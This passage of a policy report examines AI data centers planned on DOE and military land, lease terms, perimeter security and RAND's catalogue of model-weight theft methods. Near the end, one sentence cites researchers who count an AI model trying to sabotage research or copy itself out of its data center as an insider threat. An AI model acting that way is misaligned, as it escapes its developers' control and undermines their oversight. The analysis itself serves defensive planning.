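Savannah River is closer to what supporters of building on federal land have in mind. The government built the 310-square-mile site in the 1950s to make plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. NNSA (2025) offered ten tracts there totaling 3,103 acres, and expected to lease about 450 of those acres.

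Workers at the data center would not need security clearances, which require a background investigation, but they would need a badge and have to follow access rules to enter the site, according to the questions and answers attached to NNSA's *Request for Proposals*. These requirements suggest that the tracts are behind the site's outer checkpoints, but probably outside the areas with the tightest controls. The badge system provides at least a basic controlled perimeter.

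The security advantage would come from the government land around the leased parcel more than from the parcel itself. If the parcel were a 450-acre square, a building in the middle would be about 675 meters from the edge, compared with about 940 meters at the private Abilene campus. A tract near the middle of the reservation could have miles of controlled land on every side, while one at the boundary might have a public road next to it. NNSA was also willing to discuss other locations on the site.

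NNSA extended the deadline for bids from December 5, 2025, to January 9, 2026. On July 20, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. Amentum plans a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation. That power would come at first from natural gas, which would have to be brought in from outside the site, and later from nuclear power.

Amentum's selection does not give it a lease. The deal still depends on negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations. NNSA did not give a price or completion date, or say which of the ten tracts Amentum would use.

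It is also unclear whose models would run there. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle attended NNSA's information day for bidders, but none of them is among the announced partners. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) names DC BLOX, which provides digital infrastructure, as a partner. If an AI company later rents the data center, its security obligations will depend partly on its contract with Amentum's group. NNSA could use its lease with the group to require certain terms in that contract, but it would have less direct control over the AI company than over the group, which is its own tenant.

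### Paducah: a cleanup site with good connections

The government enriched uranium at Paducah until 2013. In November 2025 DOE invited offers for data centers and power plants there, with a deadline of January 30, 2026. It chose Brookfield to develop and operate the campus and NextEra Energy, a large power company, to build and own the energy infrastructure.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts private investment in a planned data center campus on department land in Kentucky at more than $100 billion. NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the campus. The campus would have a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts. About 1.2 gigawatts would be for computing, according to Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*.

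That is slightly more than the largest AI data center had in November 2026. But DOE expects construction to finish in 2031, and Tamborrino gives 2032. Microsoft's Fairwater site should be nearly twice as large by 2028. Unless its first buildings open much sooner, Paducah may not be among the largest AI data centers. It could still hold the weights of a frontier model, because companies run copies of their best models at many sites.

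DOE says it picked Paducah for its transmission lines, water, fiber and available land. The announcement does not mention security or whether the campus would be inside the old plant's fence. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) gives the property's area as roughly 3,550 acres, which makes it only about a third larger than Meta's private Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Brookfield is due to redevelop only parts of the Paducah property.

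Cleanup crews would also be coming and going close to the data center campus for decades, although DOE could screen them because they would be working for the government. DOE expects the cleanup, which includes demolishing buildings and treating polluted groundwater, to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. The developers expect to need about 8,000 construction workers and 600 permanent staff of their own.

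As at Savannah River, the announcement does not name an AI company that will use the campus. In late August 2026, DOE was still working to complete the lease. State regulators also had to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power.

### Portsmouth: the late addition

Portsmouth, another former uranium enrichment plant, was not among the four sites DOE named in July 2025, though DOE said at the time that it was considering others. According to ABC News, DOE announced a data center project there in March 2026, four months before it announced a developer for Paducah. DOE later described the Portsmouth partnership as the model for the Paducah one.

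Like Paducah, Portsmouth is going through a long cleanup. Pounds reported that DOE was also still working in August to complete the Portsmouth lease. The two projects that DOE put first are both at closed plants, where the department wants to bring in new industry. Reusing these sites makes economic sense, but it is a different aim from finding the best-protected land. A closed plant may need fewer guards as the cleanup removes the dangerous material.

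### Idaho: the most room, and no announced winner

Idaho National Laboratory has by far the most space. Its high desert site covers 890 square miles, and DOE offered private companies up to 100,000 acres of it. Exchange Monitor reported that an earlier survey had identified nearly 44,000 acres for possible leasing, including a tract that the reactor company NuScale had studied for a power plant.

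A standoff distance of five kilometers would take about 25,000 acres. Idaho offered several times that much land, which is enough if the tracts are in suitable blocks. The other three sites on DOE's list offered far less. But distance alone doesn't provide a guarded boundary. Public highways cross the Idaho reservation, and a tenant near one of them could have much less protection than the reservation's size would suggest.

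The Department of Energy opened the competition on September 8, 2025, with *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). It expected to choose several projects by mid-December. Almost a year after that date, it seems not to have announced any. When the Associated Press reviewed the department's data center projects in July 2026, it mentioned Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River, but no developer for Idaho.

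The lack of utilities may be part of the reason. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* explains that DOE would not share its electricity network, water rights or fiber connections, so developers would have to bring their own power, buy water rights on the open market and find a network provider. DOE has historically encouraged tenants there to sign separate service contracts with the company that runs the laboratory, and a data center might be able to arrange some security services the same way.

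DOE has not explained why it hasn't announced a developer for the site with the most land, and it could still announce one. Paducah has far less land but good power, water and fiber connections, and it has attracted a $100 billion plan.

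## Commercial data centers on military bases

The Air Force and the Army have offered land for commercial data centers at 19 bases since October 2025. By early December 2026 they had announced developers for two of them, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Guards at the gates and troops nearby should make bases safer than an ordinary private site. But the land at Fort Bliss is right beside the outer fence, and the Air Force plans to move its fences where it can so that the data centers are outside them.

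### How an enhanced use lease works

The legal basis for these data centers is section 2667 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the secretary of a military department lease out land that the department controls but doesn't currently need. The land can't be "excess property", meaning property the agency has no further use for, so the military offers land that it can spare now but may want back.

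A lease can normally last at most five years, but the secretary can allow a longer one after finding that it would promote national defense or be in the public interest. Data centers depend on that exception, since few investors would put billions of dollars into a building on land leased for only five years. The Army offered 50-year leases in January 2026, but in November it offered 25 years with a possible extension, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). The Air Force offered up to 50 years and told bidders that it could allow longer leases on the same grounds, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Lease Of Space For AI Data Centers At Five Bases*.

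The tenant must pay at least fair market rent, in cash, in kind or both. Utilities can count as payment in kind, and since 2017 the law has given priority to keeping a base supplied with power when the commercial grid fails. The Army wrote in its first solicitation that it wanted to "maximize" its financial return, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*.

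The tenant finances, builds, runs and eventually dismantles the data center. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, by the lawyers Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), notes that the tenant must also let the government inspect the site and must restore the land at the end. Both duties are usually lighter under a private ground lease. Inspections could help security, but officials can enforce only what the lease contains. The Army asked bidders to propose their own security plans, much as the Energy Department did at Oak Ridge.

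Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) that the government may be giving up control of the land for good. The restoration duty formally addresses this concern, but a future commander might find it hard to let the lease end if the base had come to rely on the tenant's power plant.

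The two services want different things in return for the land. The Air Force asks for rent and, where a developer builds a dedicated power source, the first right to that power during a grid outage. It would negotiate the price separately. The Army also wants computing capacity. According to Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*, it will be entitled to a percentage of the capacity at Fort Bliss and Dugway, but it doesn't seem to have announced the percentage. In its November round, the Army also required power plants that can restore electricity to the base within an hour of an outage and keep it on for at least 14 days. That would help but wouldn't be enough by itself, since Cook notes that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies.

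### The offers and their results

| Offer | Bases | Land | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, October 2025 | Edwards, Davis-Monthan, Arnold, Robins, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst | About 3,100 acres | No proposals for Arnold; no tenant announced at the others |
| Army, January 2026 | Fort Bliss, Dugway, Fort Hood, Fort Bragg | 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and 1,201 at Dugway | Developers for Fort Bliss and Dugway, both conditional |
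| Air Force, 2026 | Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear, all in Alaska | Room for up to 12 data centers | No tenant announced |
| Army, November 2026 | Nine bases, including Fort Hood and Fort Bragg again | Varies | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |

The Air Force was the first military service to offer land for commercial data centers, on October 15, 2025. About two-thirds of the land on offer was in seven parcels at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where it tests aircraft. Bidders had to show that they had built three AI data centers, drawing at least 100 megawatts of new power, in the previous three years, which probably ruled out most companies.

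The Air Force planned to choose winners by January 2026, but the competition ran late. Proposals for Arnold, in Tennessee, were due on May 29. *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, written by Miller for the base, reported that no company would submit one but did not explain why the companies had lost interest. The Air Force does not seem to have announced a tenant for any of the other four bases.

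In February, the Air Force also asked companies about three bases in Alaska (Department of the Air Force, *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*), and it later invited proposals for up to 12 data centers (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*). One of the bases, Clear Space Force Station, covers 11,500 acres about 80 miles southwest of Fairbanks (CoStar, *Pentagon's real estate mission*). If Clear were square, a building at its center would be about 3.4 kilometers from the edge, compared with 940 meters at the private Abilene campus. Few of the sites on offer are as remote, though the Air Force already occupies part of the land.

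The Army moved faster, publishing its *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) on January 21, with proposals due on February 23. On March 26, it named two companies in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center operator owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would negotiate for about 1,201 acres at Dugway.

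*Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published by In These Times in December 2026, reported that Carlyle had leased the Fort Bliss land. In March, the Army had announced only exclusive negotiations, and it seems not to have announced a signed lease since.

### Large plans and small budgets

Bisnow reports planned capacities of 2.5 to 3 gigawatts at Fort Bliss and 1 gigawatt at Dugway. Army officials told the local utility to expect 3 gigawatts of demand at Fort Bliss (The Texas Tribune, 2026). At that size, Fort Bliss would have about twice the computing capacity of the largest AI data center in November 2026, after accounting for power used by cooling and other equipment.

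The published budgets are far too small for the planned capacity. *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power"), by the Chinese journalist 李, cites the Financial Times for an investment of about $2 billion in each project. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion. At that rate, $2 billion would pay for about 53 megawatts, and the full Fort Bliss plan would cost roughly $100 billion. Nobody has announced the money for most of the capacity. The $2 billion may cover a first phase, or the land and building shells, with customers buying the chips later.

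The opening dates also look optimistic. The Army expects "initial operating capability" at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027, and at Dugway in fiscal 2029. But in late April 2026, officials were still reviewing where Fort Bliss would get its power and whether the site would connect to the regional grid.

In May, Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary that the environmental review would begin only after the Army and Carlyle signed a term sheet. The Army expected to finish the review by the end of 2026, according to Escobar (2026). That would leave about nine months for major construction, but the largest data centers can take almost two years to build. The Army could still meet its target date by opening a small building first.

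The Army's third leasing round of the year, on November 19, 2026, covers nine bases. Four are depots or arsenals: Sierra (California), Tooele (Utah), Blue Grass (Kentucky) and Pine Bluff (Arkansas). The other five are Fort Hood (Texas), Fort Bragg (North Carolina), Fort Rucker (Alabama), Fort McCoy (Wisconsin) and Joint Base Lewis-McChord (Washington). This time, a company may propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army won't consider a data center alone, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026).

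### Who the data centers would serve

A data center on a base could provide ordinary commercial computing, process sensitive military data or train frontier models. These uses need different protection because military work involves classified data, while a developer training a frontier model mostly has to protect its model weights.

The data centers the Air Force wants on its bases "will primarily support commercial use," according to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The department neither requires nor guarantees any Air Force use. If a data center's owner did win an Air Force customer, the two would sign a separate agreement outside the lease.

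The Army's plans are more mixed. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called Fort Bliss the first hyperscale data center "that the Pentagon has ever done" (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). Hyperscale data centers are very large, like those the big cloud companies run. But the Army also describes the data centers as commercial and will get only a share of their capacity. 李 reports that in the long run the Army wants campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military work and power plants.

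J News Network reports that in November the Army's first preference was for hardened, physically isolated campuses for Top Secret computing, and its second was for large data centers for AI and other heavy computing. The Top Secret campuses would be built to ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. A campus built to ICD 705 might meet some of the physical requirements of the draft SL5 standard. But an AI company's staff would presumably need security clearances to work there, and many of its engineers don't have them.

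No announced project on a base is for frontier training. Carlyle and CyrusOne don't develop leading AI models, and the Army has not named an AI company as a customer for either site. Carlyle's data center at Fort Bliss would be large enough for frontier training if built as planned, but Carlyle would also need a customer that trains frontier models. As at Paducah, a base could also hold the weights of a frontier model trained elsewhere.

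### What protection a tenant would get

In the dispute over equipment rules for these sites, an Army official urged Congress to encourage companies to build on "secure federal land", Federal News Network reported. That description is fair for a tenant deep inside a base, because armed guards already protect the gates and no foreign company can buy adjacent land. Escobar notes that Fort Bliss covers more land than Rhode Island, so it could in principle offer a much greater standoff distance than any private campus.

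The Army chose a parcel that makes little use of that space. Escobar says it is next to the base's fence line and people's homes. Army representatives told her that sites farther inside could interfere with training and testing. If the parcel were square, its center would be about 1.2 kilometers from the edge, a little more than at Abilene. But Escobar expects the data center and its power plant to fill most of the land, so some buildings would probably be much closer to the fence.

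Other bases have offered land in similar places. Nieberg found that one area at Fort Hood was within half a mile of homes and businesses, and that several possible sites at Fort Bragg were within half a mile of civilian housing. This is partly because a base can only lease out land it doesn't currently need, and a base that trains in its interior tends to have the most spare land near its edge.

Nearby troops are also a limited advantage because they have other jobs and would help protect a data center only if the commander had planned for it and kept a force ready. At Fort Bliss, the Army chose the location before completing its anti-terrorism and force protection assessments. In May 2026, two months after the Army picked Carlyle, its representatives said the assessments were still incomplete, though it may have finished them since. Escobar asked for a classified briefing on the threats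 to the site.

A data center tenant may have to supply its own guards. When the U.S. Army offered land at seven other bases for power plants in June 2026, it listed "securing" the project among the tenant's duties. If the Army's data center leases follow the same model, the tenant will hire guards much as it would on private land.

The Department of the Air Force promises to "make every effort" to set up a new perimeter, or "move the fence", so that people can reach the data center without passing through base security. If that isn't feasible, the data center's workers will have to meet the base's security requirements. A tenant outside the new fence would need its own perimeter and staff checks. The government would still own the site and control at least some of the land next to it, which would prevent a case like MineOne's on that land.

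Moving the fence so that the data center sits outside it makes sense for the base. Pettyjohn worries that private companies would get close to training exercises and test facilities. "If you're letting a lot of people on the base," she told Defense One, "there is a lot of room for potential espionage", and for sabotage. A large project can bring in thousands of construction workers, followed by technicians and suppliers for decades.

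The developer would need the same workers on private land, so this traffic is mainly a danger to the base. The simplest way to deal with it is to put the data center outside the fence, but the tenant would then lose much of the protection that made a base attractive. Keeping the data center inside and screening everyone who enters would be better for the tenant, but it would slow construction and give the base's guards more work.

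Putting a data center on a base does little to protect it from equipment that arrives with a hidden flaw. In June 2026 a senior Army official warned against two proposals in Congress to limit Chinese-sourced equipment in these data centers. The official said American industry doesn't yet make some of the necessary components, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). The official's argument was about cost and investment, but it implies that some data centers on bases would contain Chinese parts.

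Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, proposed a broader set of checks that month. His *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) would require the secretary of defense to send Congress a certification at least 90 days before signing a data center lease. The certification would cover the data center's military use, physical security, staff screening, and the origin of its hardware and software. The secretary would also have to plan for physical security early in the design and certify that the military is unlikely to need the land for 50 years. It is unclear whether his amendment was among those the House Armed Services Committee voted down in June.

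### Whether a base attracts attack

A country at war with the United States would have reasons to attack US military bases even without data centers on them. A company that builds a data center on a base therefore puts it near an existing target. The data center may also make the base a more valuable target, especially if the Army runs its own AI there.

The best evidence on air attacks comes from the Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf in March 2026. DefenseScoop reported that this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat strike on a hyperscale data center run by an American company. These were commercial facilities, which weakens the objection that building a data center on a base makes it a target, because an enemy that wants to destroy a major AI data center may attack it wherever it is.

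The strikes also show that a fence or a wide strip of empty land does little against an air attack. A long-range drone can easily fly another kilometer. The owner would need air defenses, a hardened building, or enough spare capacity elsewhere to keep operating after a hit.

Air defense is the one thing a base might offer that a private company can't buy. In June 2025, air defenses stopped most of the missiles Iran fired at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use. But Al Udeid was within easy range of a hostile state and had defenses suited to that threat. Bases inside the United States have faced much less danger from missiles, and neither service seems to have promised its tenants air defense. Small drones launched from just outside the fence are a more likely problem at home, and bases have had trouble with them.

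Iran could easily strike targets in the Gulf, but few countries could strike the American interior from their own territory. A war with one of those countries would also threaten data centers on private land. Data centers on bases might then be in greater danger, particularly at bases with an important role in the fighting, such as Clear, which hosts missile-warning radars.

In peacetime, attackers are more likely to be individuals or small groups inside the United States, as the American Security Project expects. Guards and a controlled gate help against them, and few would choose to break into a military base when easier targets are available. Being on a base therefore probably lowers the overall risk of armed attack for a data center well inside the fence. The benefit is much smaller at the edge of a base, where an attacker could get close without passing through the gate. Ralph Carrasco,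 a neighbor who opposes the Fort Bliss project, complained to In These Times that the Army was putting the data center "far away from their soldiers".

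## What a controlled perimeter stops and what it does not

A controlled perimeter mainly stops attackers who have to get close to a building. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and only about a fifth of them require getting that close. Most of the others work over the network, through tampered equipment, or through people already allowed inside, and a wider perimeter does little to stop them.

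A tenant on federal land also gets less protection from the government's perimeter than it might expect. Government ownership of the surrounding land protects any parcel within it, but most other layers of protection depend on the parcel's location, the lease terms, or whether an official has issued the right notice.

| Layer | Private owner | Federal site | Automatic for a tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|
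| Surrounding land | Controls only what it buys | The government owns it | Yes, while the government keeps it |
| Trespass law | State law | Federal law as well | Probably on a base; on DOE land, only after a notice |
| Armed guards | Can hire them under state rules | Military police or DOE's guards | No |
| Vehicle and badge checks | At its own gate | At the government's gate | Only behind that gate |
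| Limits on photography | On its own land only | Federal crime at designated installations | No |
| Bans on drone flights | Could apply under a proposed rule | In force over many sites | Only inside the restricted area |
| Stopping a drone | Can call the police | Some sites can disable drones | No |

### The land next door

Federal ownership of the surrounding land, which keeps out neighbors like MineOne, is the hardest layer of security for a private developer to copy, because a developer can buy a wider buffer only if its neighbors will sell.

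This protection can shrink over time. Exchange Monitor's *DOE provides another tract for Oak Ridge area reindustrialization* reports that the department has transferred 1,832 acres of the former K-25 site to local authorities for new businesses. The department could do the same at Paducah or Portsmouth. The government could also lease the parcel next to a data center to another company. A tenant planning to stay for decades would want its lease to give it a say in both kinds of decision.

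### Trespass law

State law governs trespass on private land and usually treats it as a minor offense. The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 860* adds a federal offense for trespass on some of the department's land, with a fine of up to $5,000. If a fence or wall encloses the property, the maximum rises to a $100,000 fine and a year in prison, so a tenant that pays for a fence could also raise the penalty for crossing it.

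The rule applies only where the Department of Energy has published a notice describing the property and posted signs around it. *Notice of 229 Boundary Revision at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2012) covers a separate 106-acre landfill and about 1,342 acres around the plant, including a buffer. Unless the department has since moved the boundary, more than half of the 3,550-acre property is outside the federal rule, and Brookfield's campus may be too.

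The Department of Energy changes these boundaries as its needs change. Its *Notice of 229 Boundary Revision for the East Tennessee Technology Park* (2014) reduced the protected area at K-25 from 422 acres to 168.7. A 2023 notice, by contrast, added a separate property to the listing for the department's Kansas City Plant, and PolicyRisk's *Oak Ridge Lab Gets New Security Perimeter Fence* describes a new boundary around a 0.744-acre lot at Oak Ridge. The department could presumably also draw a boundary around a data center on land it still owns, but the tenant would have to request it.

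Military bases have their own trespass law, section 1382 of the federal criminal code. Anyone who enters a base for an unlawful purpose, or returns after the commander has ordered them to stay away, can be imprisoned for up to six months. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the law to a protester in an area beside a public highway at Vandenberg Air Force Base, because the commander was still responsible for that land.

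By the same reasoning, the law should apply to a leased data center if the commander keeps some authority over the parcel. The Air Force plans to move the base's fence where it can so that the data center sits outside it. The law could still apply then, but the lease would need to be clear about who can order people off the land.

A trespass fine is unlikely to do much to deter a foreign intelligence service. Trespass law is more useful against protesters and curious people, and it gives guards a reason to remove someone who hasn't yet done anything else wrong.

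### Guards, gates and cameras

A private owner can hire armed guards where state law allows it. RAND's benchmark for its highest security level includes several armed guards at all times and a rule that nobody may work on the system alone, but it doesn't require the guards to be federal.

Federal guards have clearer powers of arrest, and those at nuclear weapons sites train to fight off an armed assault. But they are there to protect things other than data centers. The Energy Department's rules on deadly force mention nuclear weapons and nuclear material but not model weights. Neither the department's terms at Oak Ridge nor the Army's offers include guards for a tenant's building.

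Vehicle and badge checks are similar on private and government land, but they happen in different places. A private owner checks visitors at the edge of its parcel, while a visitor to a site on a large reservation may first have to pass a government gate miles away. Guards at a military base can also run a visitor's name through police databases that a private company can't search. A tenant behind the gate benefits from this screening, but its construction workers and suppliers have to get through it too.

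Anyone on a public road can photograph a private data center. Federal law bans unauthorized photographs of military and Energy Department installations covered by a presidential designation. A commercial data center wouldn't qualify just because it shared a reservation with one of those installations. One outside federal land might be covered, since a 1950 order extends the military ban to private companies that build classified equipment for the armed forces.

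In any case, a photography ban on the ground doesn't stop satellites, which Epoch AI already uses to follow construction.

### The air above the site

In December 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned most drone flights below 400 feet over seven nuclear sites. These included Idaho National Laboratory, Savannah River, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, but not Paducah. The FAA has similar bans over many military bases. Each ban covers a mapped area, including any leased parcels inside it, regardless of who runs them. Private owners would have to wait for a rule the FAA proposed in May 2026 to take effect, then apply for a ban over their sites.

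A flight ban keeps away careful hobbyists, but someone still has to stop the people who ignore it. A private data center owner who shoots down or jams a drone risks breaking federal laws on aircraft and radio interference. In December 2025 Congress allowed trained state and local police to use some counter-drone equipment, but it didn't give private companies the same power.

The armed forces can disable drones that threaten certain bases, and the Energy Department has similar powers at sites with nuclear material. Congress granted these powers to protect the government's own work, so they may not cover a drone that threatens only a tenant. But guards often can't tell what a drone is looking at, so they might well treat one near a leased data center as a threat to the whole site.

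### A simple standoff example

Suppose a company puts a data center in the middle of a square, 500-acre private parcel. The parcel covers about 2.02 square kilometers, so each side is about 1,422 meters long and the parcel's center is about 711 meters from the nearest edge.

Idaho National Laboratory covers 890 square miles, or about 2,305 square kilometers. If that site were square too, a building at its center would be about 24 kilometers from the nearest edge, or 34 times as far.

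Now move the 500-acre parcel to the boundary of a reservation, with one side along the outer fence. The nearest point an outsider can reach is 711 meters away, exactly as on private land. The edge parcel does have one advantage that standoff distance doesn't capture, because government land protects the other three sides:

| Building's location | Distance to nearest edge | Land outside the owner's or government's control within 2 km |
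|---|---|---|
| Center of a private 500-acre parcel | 711 m | 10.5 sq km |
| Center of the same parcel at the edge of a reservation | 711 m | 3.5 sq km |
| Center of the Idaho site | 24 km | None |

The edge parcel has only a third as much uncontrolled land nearby, so its guards have less to watch.

The Idaho figure is a best case, because it ignores the public highways across the site.

An intruder walking at 5 kilometers an hour would take eight or nine minutes to cover 711 meters and nearly five hours to cover 24 kilometers. But a few hundred meters may be enough if an alarm goes off at the fence and guards respond within 5 minutes, the stricter of the response times in the draft SL5 standard. The extra distance doesn't help if nobody notices the intruder.

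In open air, the power of a computer's stray radio signals falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 24 kilometers away would pick up about 1,100 times less power than one at 711 meters. Shielding reduces the power far more. Thiergart and colleagues want racks that process the most sensitive models to meet a National Security Agency specification that requires a reduction of about 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion, over much of the radio range.

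A private developer can install the same shielding, but many probably don't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified facilities, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against these signals.

### Which thefts require someone nearby

RAND's 38 methods of stealing model weights fall into nine categories, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them in the real world. The study doesn't sort them by distance. A rough sort gives these totals:

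| What the attacker needs | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the data center or its surroundings | 8 | Break-ins, planted devices, wiretaps, stray signals |
| Access to a company device somewhere else | 1 | A laptop in an employee's home or hotel room |
| A way into a network with no outside connection | 1 | An infected USB drive that someone carries in |
| A remote connection | 20 | Software flaws, stolen passwords, repeated queries to a model |
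| Access to a supplier | 3 | Tampered equipment or code |
| Influence over people or the company | 5 | Bribery, extortion, a planted job applicant |

The count treats all the methods as equally likely, which they aren't, and some could go in more than one row. For example, an attacker can hack an electronic lock from another country. Still, it is hard to sort the list so that most of the methods depend on the land around a data center.

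Physical methods are common enough to take seriously. RAND cites a set of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, almost 12% of which had some physical element. Physical methods will probably matter more as other defenses improve. A developer that cuts its most sensitive computers off from the internet makes many of the 20 remote methods much harder, and a foreign government then has more reason to send someone to the building. A good perimeter is therefore more useful to a developer that has already secured its network than to one that hasn't.

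Someone outside the fence would have trouble stealing the weights directly by picking up stray signals. Many experts think the files are too large to leak that way. The greater danger is that the signals reveal a short password or encryption key, which could help the attacker get the weights another way.

The eight methods also include a military takeover, which few perimeters could withstand. RAND's example is from Myanmar, where soldiers broke into data centers on the day of the 2021 coup. A takeover is unlikely in Idaho, but the risk is one reason a data center's security depends on which country it is in.

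Insiders are a much more likely problem, and a fence won't stop an employee with a valid badge. RAND asked experts to estimate how often different attackers would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defenses. The experts gave the most capable state operations better than an 80% chance of success with each of the five methods in the last row. A company with stronger defenses should do better.

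Thiergart and colleagues add a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the data center. The data center's distance from the nearest public road does not affect that risk.

A controlled perimeter does not stop tampered equipment from arriving in ordinary deliveries. The American Security Project notes that American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical parts and liquid cooling equipment from China. Even mundane equipment can help an attacker. RAND describes how hackers got into the retailer Target through its heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

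### Where the land enters the five security levels

RAND defines five security levels and lists measures that experts thought a company would need for each. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's normal security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, authorized entry only, a log of visitors |
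| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints before the machines; regular searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | More guards and electronic monitoring; no phones or other devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone; frequent inspections of equipment |

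These measures cover the building, its guards and the equipment inside. None sets a minimum standoff distance or requires control of the neighboring land. A developer could meet all the physical measures for SL3 in a city building with enough locked doors between the street and the machines.

Land matters indirectly at SL5, where RAND says protection should match that for the government's most secret intelligence. A large federal reservation makes it easier to add the layers of security that the draft SL5 standard calls for around the building, but so does a large private campus.

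The experts disagreed most about the two highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some data centers probably fall well short of the top level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centers may not be able to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

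Later proposals haven't given the surrounding land a much larger role. Lee's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes six layers of security for AI data centers, one of which is physical access. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, sets out a national program with facility security as one of its five parts.

The biggest change since 2024 is in the feasibility of SL5. RAND originally said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design that companies can build now with proven technology. The design splits the computer system into separate parts, uses one-way data connections, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly.

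The design is for running finished models rather than training them. It also limits outside connections, software changes and physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But its main protections are inside the facility, which weakens the argument that a developer needs a very large reservation to reach SL5.

A company choosing a site now has no finished federal standard for how much land it needs. For a July 2026 workshop, NIST scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the draft SL5 standard and a government framework for data center security. Guo and Tomlinson took comments until late September on their draft, which leaves out the perimeter.

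### How real perimeters have performed

Y-12, on the Oak Ridge reservation, stores highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the outside of its main uranium storage building. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed blood on it and struck it with a hammer.

The alarms worked, but in a report the next month the Energy Department's inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response. According to the report, guards had become used to false alarms, an important camera had been broken for about six months, and guards who heard the hammering had assumed it was maintenance work. The inspector general also criticized the department's supervision of its contractors.

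In 2012, three unarmed activists reached one of the most sensitive buildings at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant, despite its fences, armed guards and surrounding government land. They didn't get inside, though they don't seem to have tried. The Department of Energy replaced the guard contractor afterward. This is a single case, but it shows that extra distance gives little protection when guards don't respond properly to an alarm.

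A controlled perimeter also doesn't keep out drones. In December 2023, drones flew over or near Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on many nights during a 17-day period. The military didn't shoot any down, and officials haven't publicly identified the operators. At the time, the law let bases disable drones only in limited circumstances. Disabling them could also have endangered people nearby through falling debris or stray radio interference.

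Other bases have had the same problem as Langley. In February 2025, General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, told senators that the military had detected drones about 350 times at roughly 100 installations in the previous year. Some probably belonged to harmless hobbyists. Congress and the Pentagon have since moved to give commanders more freedom to act, so a base today may respond better than Langley did.

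A few weeks after the Langley flights, a Chinese graduate student flew a drone near Newport News Shipbuilding, a private shipyard in the same part of Virginia that builds nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. The drone got stuck in a tree. A court later sentenced the student to six months in prison under the federal photography laws. Those laws applied on private land because the yard held classified ships, but prosecutors could use them only after the flight, and partly because the drone happened to get stuck.

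The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2023 that Chinese nationals had entered or tried to enter US bases and other sensitive federal sites as many as 100 times in recent years. Officials suspected that some were testing security, while others appeared to be lost tourists.

Private data centers have had failures too. RAND describes attackers who broke into a data center in Chicago, overpowered a guard and stole equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. But private operators generally don't have to report intrusions, so nobody can fairly compare their record with the government's.

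### What remains outside the fence

Every data center needs things its perimeter can't enclose. In December 2022, someone shot at two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, near Fort Bragg, and cut power to about 45,000 customers. Even a data center with its own power plant might get its fuel through a pipeline that crosses private land.

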